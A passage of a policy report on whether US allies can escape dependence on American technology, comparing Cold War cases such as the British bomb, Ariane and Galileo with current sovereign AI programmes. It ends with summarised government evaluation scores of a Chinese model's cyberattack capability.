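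Signing the supply-chain partnership did not secure a better position under American chip controls either. The ten signatories stressed the importance of mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies, but four days later one of them, Singapore, was among the five countries that came under the new American licence requirement for AI chips. Washington may have had good reasons, but it treated the partnership and the country ranking as separate matters. A government that joins to get better access to chips or models may therefore not get it.

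### Speed and exclusion

Pax Silica produced its second major security text within a year of its first, while Wassenaar's founders needed more than two years after CoCom closed to set up the new arrangement. This comparison makes Pax Silica look more effective than it is, because Wassenaar's founders finished with detailed control lists and a reporting procedure, and Pax Silica has neither. The matching controls on quantum computers are better evidence that small groups can move quickly, because governments changed their laws.

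The San Francisco group usefully includes Israel, Qatar, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, which do not belong to Wassenaar. Singapore and the Emirates are major trading hubs through which restricted goods can pass. Five of America's nine partners, including India, were in the capped middle group under the 2025 chip rule. The selection seems to reflect investment, energy and shipping routes at least as much as old alliances.

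But the ten do not include the Netherlands, home of ASML, or Taiwan, which makes most of the world's leading chips. The group can act without them, but it can hardly control the supply chain. Some EU governments worry that Washington's rules are too broad and could limit their own technology policy. France has been harsher, describing Pax Silica as an attempt to "colonize Europe", according to a Euronews report that Tao cites.

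China objects to the whole approach. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, calls the signatories an "exclusive small circle". China has an obvious interest in saying so, and any such coalition is partly meant to exclude some states. But other countries are likely to sympathize with the complaint, because in August the United States drafted a letter telling 35 countries that they could not also join China's rival AI framework (Stanciuc, *Pax Silica*, 2026), though Washington may have softened the draft.

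Such an ultimatum would make the group more coherent and probably smaller. CoCom's experience suggests that the lost cooperation could outweigh the gain in coherence, since Sweden and Switzerland cooperated quietly without ever joining. A trading hub that depends on both American chips and Chinese customers might accept a similar arrangement today if it did not have to take sides publicly.

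## When allies who were refused technology built their own

A government that dislikes its place in a supplier's ranking can try to stop needing the supplier. After 1945 American allies tried this with atomic weapons, large computers, space rockets, satellite navigation and satellite parts. The United States refused them outright in some cases and only left them unsure of its terms in others.

The allies usually had other reasons to build, such as prestige, jobs or defence, so a programme that followed a refusal was not necessarily a response to it. To judge whether it was, it helps to check what the ally was doing before the refusal and how other countries reacted to the same terms.

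### Britain's atomic bomb

British, Canadian and American scientists worked on the atomic bomb together during the war, and in 1944 Churchill and Roosevelt privately agreed that the cooperation should continue afterwards. Few members of Congress knew about the agreement. In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing nuclear information with any other country, including allies, and allowed the death penalty for the worst breaches.

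On 8 January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly authorised work on a British atomic bomb. According to the UK Government's *What's the Context?* (2022), an account by official historians, they acted against American wishes and knew that the country could not afford it. The ministers responsible for spending were not at the meeting. According to a British Academy chronology, two senior economic ministers, Hugh Dalton and Stafford Cripps, had objected the previous October to spending £30–40 million over five years on a uranium enrichment plant. Ernest Bevin, the Foreign Secretary, overcame their objections by insisting on a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it".

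When Churchill returned to office in 1951, he found that the previous government had spent nearly £100 million on developing an atomic bomb without openly telling Parliament. Britain successfully tested its first bomb in October 1952, but within a month the United States tested a hydrogen device about four hundred times as powerful. Britain decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb too, and first successfully tested a full-scale design in November 1957.

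The McMahon Act cannot have started the British programme, because in December 1945, eight months before Congress passed the act, ministers had authorised a reactor to make plutonium. In November 1945 Churchill, then leader of the opposition, told Parliament that he took it as agreed that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. Ministers may already have expected a refusal, since Clement Attlee, the Prime Minister, had been pressing President Truman for cooperation since August 1945 and had received little more than soothing replies. But Britain also had the scientists, who were coming home from the American project, and it had no formal American promise of protection until NATO was founded in 1949. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of the programme, concluded that Britain had to make its own atomic deterrent if it wanted to be sure of having one.

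The refusal probably had more influence on how much Britain built. In 1949 the two governments discussed a plan to make most of the weapons in the United States and give Britain a share. The talks ended after Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had worked on the wartime project, confessed in early 1950 to spying for the Soviet Union. If the talks had succeeded, Britain might have settled for a smaller weapons industry.

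Many in London also saw an independent bomb as a way to restore cooperation with the United States. Attlee wrote to Bevin in 1946 that the Americans should not get the impression that "we cannot get on without them", but he kept seeking their help. A British Academy essay on British nuclear thinking finds that officials wanted influence in Washington and a place in arms-control talks, and finds "scarcely any trace" of the belief that a great nation should never trust its defence to anyone else.

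### The agreement of 1958

Britain got what it wanted in July 1958, when Congress amended the law and the two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement. They began exchanging weapon designs, and Britain soon put a version of an American warhead into its own bombs. It also bought an American reactor for its first nuclear submarine.

The amended law allowed the United States to share design information only with allies that had made "substantial progress" in developing atomic weapons. Britain was the only ally that qualified, so its bomb was a legal condition of access. But Britain had by then been a nuclear power for more than five years and had obtained only limited exchanges, which suggests that the bomb alone was not enough to persuade the Americans.

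In between, in October 1957, the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite on a rocket that could also carry a warhead to an American city. Eisenhower wanted to pool the allies' scientific effort, and the United States had less reason to hide weapon designs from a country that had its own. Sputnik explains the timing better than the British tests do. But West Germany and Italy were just as exposed to Soviet missiles, and neither received any designs. Once the Americans had a reason to share, an ally's own capability seems to have decided whether it could benefit.

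### Skybolt and the choice to depend

Four years later Britain faced a similar shock and responded differently. In 1960 it had cancelled Blue Streak, its own long-range missile, because it expected to buy Skybolt, an American missile launched from bombers. At the end of 1962 the Kennedy administration cancelled Skybolt, which was expensive and had failed its early tests. Britain's bombers were becoming easier to shoot down, and the government had no alternative ready.

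Harold Macmillan, the Prime Minister, still chose an American missile after this, although it should have been a strong argument for a British one. He met Kennedy at Nassau that December and agreed to buy Polaris, which is launched from submarines. Britain built the submarines and the warheads and sent the first boat on patrol in 1968. It promised to assign the force to NATO except when its supreme national interests were at stake. Britain still relies on American missiles, now Trident, for its deterrent.

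Macmillan could accept this because Washington replaced the cancelled Skybolt missile within weeks with a better one, Polaris, for much less than developing a British equivalent would have cost, and because Britain kept the warheads and the decision to fire. Kennedy also offered Polaris to France. De Gaulle turned it down in January 1963, partly on principle and partly because France had neither a submarine nor a warhead for it. The Skybolt affair counts against the rule that allies who lose access will build their own.

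### A computer for the French bomb

France tested its first atomic bomb in February 1960, then began to consider a hydrogen bomb. Designing one took a massive amount of calculation, and the fastest computers came from American companies. President Johnson told officials in *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) to block any sale, joint research or exchange between companies that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of France's nuclear forces. He also wanted to keep the United States from being identified as a major supplier.

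The customer, the French Atomic Energy Commission (CEA), had a civil side and a weapons division, and was interested in the large computers that Control Data and IBM announced in 1964. Late that year, US Secretary of State Dean Rusk was undecided about two computer sales. He wrote in *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President's Special Assistant* that the question was mostly whether blocking them would slow the French enough to justify interfering in trade. In the same letter, he urged the White House to approve a French request for 63 kilograms of enriched uranium. The two governments had signed an agreement on the uranium in 1959 but had none covering the computers, so refusing the uranium would have looked like breaking a promise.

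Washington refused the licence in May 1965, according to the historian Mounier-Kuhn's *Les supercalculateurs* (2013). In October 1966 the French finance minister, Michel Debré, and the US Treasury Secretary, Henry Fowler, reached a compromise that allowed the machines for the CEA's civil side but not for its weapons division. The civil side got a Control Data 6600 a year later, about two and a half years after the refusal, and a large IBM computer in 1968.

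Meanwhile, de Gaulle's government launched the Plan Calcul in 1966 to create a French computer industry, led by a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII). The American refusal helped the plan's supporters, but the plan's contents don't fit well with popular accounts, which often present it as the answer to that refusal. Mounier-Kuhn describes the main goal as a range of medium-sized business machines. The plan also included a large scientific computer, the P4, but only in very vague terms, and CII never brought it to market. The company's most powerful product, the Iris 80, was roughly equal to a model 60 in IBM's 360 family, well below the machines that the CEA had wanted.

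The loss of Machines Bull, France's main computer maker, explains the plan at least as well as the licence refusal does. Bull ran into financial trouble, and the American company General Electric took control of it in 1964. *Plan Calcul* (2022) cites an archived French government paper on Bull from January 1964, more than a year before the refusal. Without the refusal, France would probably still have had some computer programme, though perhaps a smaller one with less support from de Gaulle.

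The plan failed commercially. The government had wanted CII to become a normal industrial company, but according to *Plan Calcul* the state ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer. CII had to compete with IBM for civilian buyers, and public agencies did not always want its machines. In 1975 the government gave up on a separate national company and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull, which was under American control.

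French buyers had never lost access to American computers altogether. Mounier-Kuhn counts 148 large machines of all makes in France in 1969, more than in any other European country. The refusal applied to one division of one agency, and it did not stop that division's work, since France tested a hydrogen bomb in August 1968. The shortage of computing power may have slowed the designers, but the French government had also given them little support until 1966, so the American refusal does not explain the whole delay.

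By the mid-1970s the ban was causing disputes within the United States. Henry Kissinger, then Secretary of State, had indicated to the French that he would favour a request for a newer Control Data computer, the 7600, for weapons design. The French ordered one. IBM then complained, because officials had consistently told it that such sales were forbidden. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, reported in 1975 that the departments were reluctant to approve the licence because the rules of 1964 and 1966 were still in force. Some officials wanted concessions from France in return, such as signing the treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The two advisers thought one computer was far too little to offer for such a concession.

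*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* recommended in 1976 that Ford approve the sale. Kissinger argued that a refusal would offend the French and might push them to combine several less powerful American computers they already had. A refusal would not stop their nuclear programme, he wrote, "though it may slow that process somewhat". Ford did not mark a decision on the memorandum.

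The weapons division eventually got French supercomputers, but long after the Plan Calcul had ended. From the late 1990s it needed simulations to replace nuclear tests, so it helped a French manufacturer design the machines. According to the CEA, this was to ensure that the division would have them permanently and without hindrance. Its computing power grew 500,000-fold in about twenty years. Several of those machines used American processors, so France could assemble the computers itself but still relied on American companies for their most important part.

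### Did capability buy access?

The British case suggests that an ally could regain American favour by building the technology itself, but the French case shows that it took much more than that. Before the first French test, US officials discussed when France might qualify for help under the amended law. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 422d Meeting of the National Security Council* records Secretary of State Christian Herter's view that the French knew a single explosion would not be enough. Eisenhower suggested keeping to the wording of the law, which referred to demonstrating a nuclear capability.

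When Johnson confirmed the policy of not helping in 1964, France had tested several bombs and was putting nuclear-armed bombers into service. The policy made an exception for countries that would assign their nuclear forces to NATO and follow its targeting plans. Britain had agreed to this at Nassau, but de Gaulle refused, and in 1966 he took France out of NATO's military command.

American help came in the 1970s, even though France stayed out. *Memorandum From President Ford to Secretary of Defense Schlesinger* authorised assistance with the design, guidance, propellants and reliability of a new generation of French missiles. Kissinger's argument about the computer is direct evidence that French progress had made refusal seem less worthwhile. But fifteen years had passed since the first French test, and the American and French governments had changed. Kissinger also hoped the computer would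 encourage France to cooperate on controlling exports of nuclear technology. France probably needed both its own capability and better relations with Washington to get this help.

France was never as independent as de Gaulle claimed. Its first nuclear bombers needed American-built tanker aircraft to reach their more distant targets. French crews were using these tankers, which the United States had sold to France, while Washington was refusing French weapons designers a computer. Some historians doubt that the French nuclear force was independent or credible before 1974.

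### Symphonie and the Ariane rocket

France and West Germany agreed on 6 June 1967 to develop Symphonie, an experimental communications satellite, according to the European Space Agency's chronology *1964-2014*. They had no reliable rocket to launch it, so in 1968 the project's directors asked NASA. NASA replied that October that it would launch two satellites for a fee if both sides agreed that the satellites were experimental. The directors concluded that NASA would refuse to launch a commercial successor.

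The Americans were protecting Intelsat, the international organisation that ran a single global satellite network. The United States initially held 61 per cent of it, and American companies built most of its equipment. Since 1965, US policy had been to withhold help from foreign communications satellites that might compete with Intelsat.

The United States then changed its terms several times, so Europeans planning a satellite business could not tell whether they would have a rocket. In October 1970 a senior American diplomat, U. Alexis Johnson, wrote that the United States would launch a European satellite unless Intelsat's members found against it, which the Europeans took to mean that two thirds of the members would have to object. Four months later Johnson wrote that two thirds would have to approve. The United States also linked launches to European participation in the Space Shuttle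 programme, then dropped the link in 1971. In October 1972 President Nixon offered launches for peaceful satellites, but kept conditions for communications satellites that the two sides interpreted differently.

Europe was already developing its own rocket, Europa, through an organisation founded in 1964. Its first stage was Britain's cancelled Blue Streak missile. A launch failed in November 1971. In March 1973 France offered to pay a major part of the cost of a replacement, and in April governments gave up Europa. That July, according to ESA's *The origins of Ariane*, ministers agreed that France would get its launcher, West Germany would get Spacelab (a laboratory to fly on the American Shuttle) and Britain would get a maritime communications satellite. Each government had to contribute to the others' projects to get its own.

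Roy Gibson, the agency's first director-general, later said of the terms for Symphonie, "This certainly strengthened Europe's resolve to go ahead with its own launcher," as quoted by SpaceNews. "Strengthened" seems the right word, since the project already had backers. Britain and West Germany faced the same conditions as France but drew different conclusions. British governments had argued since 1966 that buying American launches was cheaper, and the West Germans were more interested in working with NASA. Symphonie itself was not mainly a response to American restrictions. The CIA's *The Symphonie Communications Satellite Program* attributes it to a mix of technological, economic, political and prestige motives, chiefly a wish to strengthen Europe's aerospace industry against the American one.

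Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* recounts that Symphonie flew on American rockets in December 1974 and August 1975, for experimental and humanitarian use only. Ariane first flew on 24 December 1979, according to ESA, eleven years after NASA's letter. France paid more than 60 per cent of Ariane's development costs. European governments also accepted higher running costs, agreeing in 1971 to prefer a European launcher even if it cost up to 25 per cent more than a foreign one.

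Ariane did much better than the Plan Calcul. Intelsat itself ordered a launch in 1977, before Ariane had flown, according to a founder's account in Via Satellite. By the early 1990s Ariane had most of the world's commercial launch market. Its builders deserve credit, but they were also lucky that the United States, which had planned to launch nearly everything on the Shuttle, stopped using it for commercial satellites after the Challenger accident of 1986.

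Europe continued to cooperate with NASA throughout. The United States had refused to make firm promises on launches, but it was still Europe's main partner in human spaceflight when Spacelab first flew on the Shuttle in 1983.

Ariane later lost its lead. Europe had no large rocket of its own for a year before Ariane 6 flew in July 2024. In 2025 the United States made 193 launches, China 93 and European companies seven, according to The Parliament Magazine's *The EU's space ambition has a rocket problem*.

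### GPS and Galileo

The US Defense Department runs the Global Positioning System (GPS) and has long let anyone use its civil signal for free. Until 2000 it deliberately degraded that signal, so civilian users' positions could be off by up to about 100 metres, while American forces got much more accurate ones. It could also jam the civil signal over a war zone, and allies had no say in any of these decisions.

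The European Commission proposed a European system, Galileo, in February 1999. In May 2000 President Clinton ended the deliberate errors, which made civil GPS roughly ten times as accurate overnight. European governments still approved Galileo in March 2002, which suggests that poor accuracy was not their main complaint. They wanted a system that a foreign military could not switch off, and President Chirac had warned that without such projects Europe would become a vassal of the United States. They also expected jobs and a share of a growing market.

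In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the Pentagon's deputy head, wrote to European defence ministers to object that Galileo could put NATO operations at risk. Its encrypted government signal would have overlapped with a new American military signal, so American forces could not have jammed Galileo's signal without disrupting their own. Under a June 2004 agreement, the Europeans moved their signal and both sides adopted a common design for a civil one. Ordinary phones now use Galileo and GPS together. The United States had a strong reason to negotiate once it was clear that Europe would go ahead, and this may be the best example of a capability giving its builders influence before it existed.

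Galileo was very late and cost far more than planned. Governments had hoped to open it in 2008 and to have private companies pay two thirds of the deployment cost. The companies could not agree on terms, and in 2007 the European Union took over the whole bill. The first services began in December 2016, nearly eighteen years after the Commission's proposal. By then, press reports put the cost at more than €10 billion. The system is good, and since 2023 it has offered free corrections that allow positions accurate to about 20 centimetres. But it failed for almost a week in July 2019, and most users hardly noticed because their receivers fell back on GPS.

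Japan also relied on GPS, but it built a few satellites to supplement the system over its own region, and only later planned enough of them to work without it. American control of GPS therefore doesn't by itself explain why Europe built its own system.

After Britain voted to leave the European Union, the Union shut British companies out of the secure parts of Galileo and refused Britain the access it wanted to the encrypted signal. The British government announced a £92 million study of a national system and expected the system itself to cost £3 billion to £5 billion, but dropped the idea in 2020. Britain still had access to the American military signal, and a complete system was hard for one country to justify.

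Galileo has not ended Europe's dependence on American space technology. In 2023, when Europe had no rocket available, the European Commission signed a €180 million deal with SpaceX to launch Galileo satellites, The Parliament Magazine reports. SpaceX put four of them into orbit in 2024. CSIS's *Strategic Ambition vs Structural Dependency* argues that reliance on American space capabilities still leaves Europe vulnerable to changes in US foreign policy.

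### Satellites without American parts

In the late 1990s, congressional investigators found that two American satellite makers had improperly helped Chinese engineers after failed launches. Congress responded by having commercial satellites regulated as weapons from March 1999, under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department runs.

The rules were aimed at China but also applied to allies. A French manufacturer that used an American component now needed permission to buy it, to discuss some of its technical details and to send the finished satellite to the launch site. The State Department would not approve launches from China. Alcatel Space, a French company that later became part of Thales Alenia Space, therefore designed and advertised satellites with no ITAR parts. One of them, Chinasat 6B, launched on a Chinese rocket in July 2007.

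The regulations' effect is easier to see here than in the other cases. Alcatel had built satellites for years and would have continued anyway, but it had no reason to avoid good American components until the rules made them a liability. The European Space Agency started a programme in 2004 to develop European replacements for the same reason. These efforts cost much less than Ariane or Galileo because European companies already knew how to make almost everything else in a satellite.

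The rules also hurt American companies, which told the US Commerce Department in a 2007 review that the rules had cost them about $2.35 billion in foreign sales over four years. Industry figures show that the American share of world satellite-making revenue fell from over 60 per cent before 1999 to about 40 per cent afterwards. The rules cannot explain the whole fall, because demand also collapsed after the telecoms boom ended in 2000, and a few large orders can change the share substantially in any year.

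Thales Alenia's claim to have built satellites without American parts was partly false. In 2013 Aeroflex, an American electronics supplier, agreed to pay an $8 million penalty for exporting controlled components, some of which ended up in Thales Alenia satellites. Thales Alenia blamed its suppliers for misclassifying the parts and gave up the product line. Removing a foreign supplier from a complicated product is hard even for a company that is trying.

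Congress let the President loosen the rules in 2013, and most commercial satellites returned to Commerce Department licensing in November 2014, but the ban on Chinese launches stayed. For several years, the strict rules had given an allied company a commercial reason to send advanced satellites to China for launch, which Congress had wanted to prevent.

### The cases compared

These refusals gave an argument to people who already wanted a national or European programme, and sometimes determined which elements it had to include. None of them created an ally's ambition. The refusal of satellite parts came closest, but there the ally only had to replace some components.

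Whether these programmes succeeded depended a good deal on how fast the technology changed. A British bomb did not have to match the latest American design to deter an attack, and a navigation satellite stays useful for a decade or more. But CII had to catch up with IBM again in every generation, with far fewer customers to pay for it. Ariane is a partial counterexample because it succeeded even though it also had to win commercial orders, but rockets changed slowly at the time and its main competitor withdrew.

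| Case | Refused or uncertain | What the ally built | Delay and cost | Quality | Cooperation afterwards | Would it have built anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1946 | All nuclear information | Atomic bomb, then hydrogen bomb | 6 years to the first test; nearly £100 million by 1951 | Worked, but a generation behind | Very close from 1958 | Almost certainly, perhaps on a smaller scale |
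| France, 1965 | Large computers for the CEA; for its weapons division alone after 1966 | A national computer company | No large scientific computer resulted; years of subsidies and state orders | Commercial failure | Missile assistance by the 1970s | Probably, because of Bull |
| France and West Germany, 1968 | Launches for commercial communications satellites | Ariane | 11 years; France paid over 60 per cent of development | Led the commercial market by the early 1990s | Continued, including Spacelab | France probably; the others doubtful |
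| European Union, 1999 | Control over GPS, but not its use | Galileo | Nearly 18 years; over €10 billion | Very good, with one long outage | Shared civil signal after the 2004 agreement | Possibly, for industry and prestige |
| European satellite makers, 1999 | Free use of American parts | Satellites sold as ITAR-free | 8 years to Chinasat 6B; cheap compared with Ariane or Galileo | Good satellites, but some had controlled parts | Easier licensing from 2014 | The satellites yes, the ITAR-free design no |

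## Whether allies can build or borrow frontier AI now

An ally that uses American AI faces roughly the same choice that European governments faced over satellite navigation before they built Galileo. It can keep using American models and accept the risk of losing access, pay for a fallback, or try to develop near-frontier models of its own.

### When a fallback pays for itself

Suppose access to frontier AI is worth V a year to a country, and p is the probability that the supplier cuts it off for the whole of a given year. A fallback preserves a share q of that value during a cutoff. It costs c every year, whether or not a cutoff happens. On average, the fallback pays for itself when

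p × q × V > c

No government knows p, but it can divide c by q × V to find the break-even probability, then judge whether the real risk is higher or lower. The figures below are illustrative, with V set at 100.

| Option | Share of value kept (q) | Yearly cost (c) | Break-even probability (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap fallback | 0.7 | 2 | 3% |
| Expensive fallback | 0.7 | 10 | 14% |
| Near-frontier independence | 0.9 | 60 | 67% |

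On these figures, a government that puts the risk at one in twenty should buy only the cheap fallback. Independence pays only if the government expects a year-long cutoff in two years out of three. For a country that already has the expensive fallback, independence would cost an extra 50 a year and preserve an extra 20 in a year of cutoff, so it would lose money even if the cutoff were certain.

Real cutoffs may be much shorter. The one in June 2026 lasted eighteen days, or about 5 per cent of a year. If a cutoff that long happened every year, and losses were proportional to its length, a fallback with q = 0.7 would save about 3.5 a year, enough to justify the cheap version but not the expensive one.

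The formula leaves out several reasons for building a national system. One is prestige, which counted for a lot in the British and French nuclear programmes. A national programme also trains engineers who may later help other industries, and a good domestic model is useful even in years without a cutoff.

Governments can also share the cost. If seven countries of equal size split the 60 equally, each pays about 8.6, and the break-even probability for independence falls to just under 10 per cent (ignoring what each pays to run the model). But each country then depends on the other six, and Britain's exclusion from the secure parts of Galileo shows that partners can also exclude one another.

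The most important omission is probably bargaining power. A country with a fallback is harder to threaten, which helps it even if the supplier never cuts it off.

### Theories of economic coercion

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) examines what a state can do when it controls the hubs of a network that other countries use. The state can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") or gather information from what passes through the hubs (the "panopticon effect"). The paper's main cases are the internet and SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international transfers.

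"Weaponized Interdependence" (2019) argues that a state needs suitable laws and agencies, as well as a central position in a network, to use that network against other countries. According to the paper, the United States could collect information from internet traffic but had no institutions for cutting other countries off from the internet. The order to Anthropic in June 2026 suggests that the United States can cut other countries off from AI models, although the order's legal basis was weak.

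The panopticon effect matters to allies too. A foreign ministry that uses a hosted American model sends its questions to an American company's servers. Running a model domestically avoids this daily exposure, a benefit the formula also leaves out.

Farrell and Newman expect states to stay in a network until it does them more harm than good. They argue that the United States has more to fear from allies leaving than from rivals, because Western European countries are best able to set up alternatives. But they thought Europe's first attempts to avoid the American financial system might have little practical effect in the short term. Their caution was justified, since many European companies left Iran under American pressure despite their own governments' objections.

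*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models a similar problem mathematically. Governments first decide how much to support domestic alternatives to the goods of a dominant country, or hegemon. The hegemon then demands concessions and threatens to withhold its goods from any country that refuses. It cannot demand more than a country would lose by refusing, so its power depends on how much worse off that country would be without the goods.

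In the example above, a country with no fallback would lose 100 in a year-long cutoff, so it might concede up to 100 to avoid one. With either fallback it would lose 30, so it would concede at most 30. Near-frontier independence would lower both figures to 10, a much smaller improvement for far more money.

Clayton and colleagues also find that a hegemon's power rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply. A hegemon that controls 85 per cent of an input has much less power than one that controls 95 per cent, because the additional 10 per cent available elsewhere can give a medium-sized country a workable alternative. For an ally that relies on American AI, a second supplier could therefore be very valuable even if its models were somewhat worse.

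In the simplest version of the model, every country cuts itself off completely from the hegemon, and all of them end up worse off than if there had been no coercion and no defence against it. The hegemon can do better by committing to limit its threats, since other countries then have less reason to cut ties.

The prediction of a complete break probably does not apply to frontier AI. The simple model is about financial services and assumes that every country can produce an alternative from its own resources. Few countries could build a frontier model that way.

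### What the frontier costs

If costs keep growing as they have since 2020, a single training run for a large frontier model will cost more than $1 billion by 2027, according to estimates collected by Woodward and Rogoyski. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3–5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power. A one-gigawatt data centre costs nearly $40 billion. Some of these figures come from consultancies and are best treated as order-of-magnitude estimates. For comparison, private investment in AI in the United States was about $286 billion in 2025.

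A fallback is far cheaper. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that domestic infrastructure for running open or licensed models costs from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs less than $10 million, and testing models and training staff costs tens of millions a year. The large cluster alone therefore costs at least ten times as much as a fallback, and possibly a hundred times as much. In the illustrative figures, independence cost six to thirty times as much as a fallback, which may understate the difference.

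Old capabilities get cheaper quickly. By 2026 a developer could spend under $10 million to reproduce a model that had cost several times as much to train three years earlier. This helps a country that wants a fallback but does little to help it catch up, because the leaders have better models by then.

The estimate that the United States and China hold ninety per cent of frontier computing power also appears in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government projects by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The figure relies on a June 2025 analysis and describes where the chips are. American companies also run data centres in allied countries, so the United States probably controls a larger share of this computing power than it hosts.

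### Announcements, money and models

*Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (CNAS, 2026) reports that the CNAS index of government-backed AI projects grew from one project in January 2023 to 184 by the middle of 2026, in 67 countries and the European Union. Most governments are buying computers, and infrastructure made up 80 per cent of the 41 projects added in the first half of 2026.

The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two thirds of the investment governments have disclosed. The disclosed total is a poor guide to actual spending because it adds early plans and signed contracts to money already spent. CNAS also finds that more than three fifths of projects have a foreign partner, and four fifths of those involve an American company. NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects.

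The rush began before the June cutoff. Governments started 51 projects in the second half of 2025, the busiest six months in the index. The index's data end in June, too early to show how governments reacted to the cutoff.

South Korea has gone further than most allies by releasing a large model. A group led by SK Telecom published A.X K1 in December 2025 with government support, and anyone can download the weights. The model has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active at any one time. According to CNAS, the group trained it on about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, using up to 1,536 NVIDIA chips for 73 days.

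A.X K1 was a serious national effort, but it was far from the frontier. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 2 × 10^24 operations for A.X K1. That is a fiftieth of the threshold in the January 2025 rule and about a twenty-fifth of what the largest models had used by that month.

CNAS says every other model that a government outside the United States and China has helped to train from scratch is also far behind the frontier. About two thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. They can still be useful. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted Apertus, a Swiss model, to translate confidential documents, and the adapted model does this better than an open model from the American company Meta.

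Europe's largest new project since the cutoff is the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI), a non-profit research laboratory that seven countries launched in Paris on 2 December 2026 with the European Commission's support. The French president's office called it historic in *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Private partners have pledged €800 million over five years, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that initial funding is over €1 billion and that work is expected to start in the second quarter of 2027.

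EFAI would have 100 million hours of chip time a year, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI, un laboratoire de recherche* (2026), a machine-written news summary. That equals about 11,400 chips running continuously, compared with some 550,000 in Colossus 2, an American cluster. EFAI could repeat the South Korean training run more than thirty times a year. If it spent the whole year's chip time on one model, using similar chips, it would reach about 7 × 10^25 operations, roughly the scale of the largest models in early 2025. Newer chips could increase this severalfold, but the leaders will have them too.

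EFAI plans to study new designs, including models of the physical world, rather than just copy American models. This is a sensible use of a limited budget, though it may not work.

EFAI was probably not a response to the June cutoff. France, Germany and the Commission were already planning a non-profit called the European Frontier AI Initiative for the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, by the European think tank CFG. If EFAI is the same project under a new name, it will start work more than a year late. At the end of November, an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). By that estimate, Europe would have five to fourteen months left when EFAI starts.

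SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, also runs a competition called Next Frontier AI. Ten teams have been working since July. According to SPRIND's *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?*, each can receive up to €25 million, and up to three will remain after two years. SPRIND will then help each remaining team try to raise up to €1 billion. That is about the cost of one large training run in 2027, and a successful team would still need a computing cluster.

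The European Union's larger AI investment plans depend on outside money. Its InvestAI programme aims to mobilise €200 billion and build four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each. These centres would be large enough for serious model development, but they would use imported chips, and European industry pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry. The EU also plans a €50 billion technology fund. *Why the EU's €50bn bet on AI and quantum* (Gupta, 2026) argues that the EU usually meets its targets when it buys something itself or guarantees a market, and misses them when it relies on private investors, as this fund does. The failure of private financing for Galileo, the EU's satellite navigation system, supports this argument.

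| Country or group | Programme | Money | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven European countries, including France | EFAI | Over €1 billion initially | Launched; work due to start in 2027 |
| Germany | Next Frontier AI | Up to €25 million per team | Ten teams at work |
| European Union | Technology equity fund | €50 billion target | Depends on private investors |
| Denmark | Gefion supercomputer | €67 million investment in its operator | Announced in November for an existing operator |
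| Britain | Sovereign AI fund | £500 million | Launched in March |
| Canada | Computing for AI | C$2 billion over five years | Announced in 2024 |
| South Korea | A.X K1 | Undisclosed | Model released in December 2025 |

Denmark's €67M investment looks modest beside the others, but it goes to DCAI, a company that already runs the Gefion supercomputer. The investment is meant to give businesses and public institutions wider access to domestic computing, according to Tech.eu's *Denmark backs sovereign AI ambitions with €67M investment in Gefion operator DCAI* (2026). That makes it closer to a fallback than an attempt to reach the frontier.

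The British, Canadian and South Korean programmes in the table all predate the June cutoff. Sovereign Fields (2026), an online tracker, describes the British fund as part of a wider £18 billion programme, but most of that total is for infrastructure. Japan is among the biggest investors listed in the CNAS index, and Woodward and Rogoyski say it is building selected fallbacks while staying in global supply chains.

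None of these programmes is large enough to give an ally independent capability soon. But they could fund very good fallbacks, especially if governments start from a model someone else has trained.

### Chinese models as the main substitute

The most capable models that an ally can download are Chinese. In July 2026 the British AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 on cyberattacks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports the results.

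In one test, models had to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model a month earlier. But K3 never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any program on the target.

The other test simulated an attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17 and GLM-5.2 reached step 11.

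| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | K3's result as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.6 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 | About 0.15 |
| Flaws exploited to run any program, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average | 0 |

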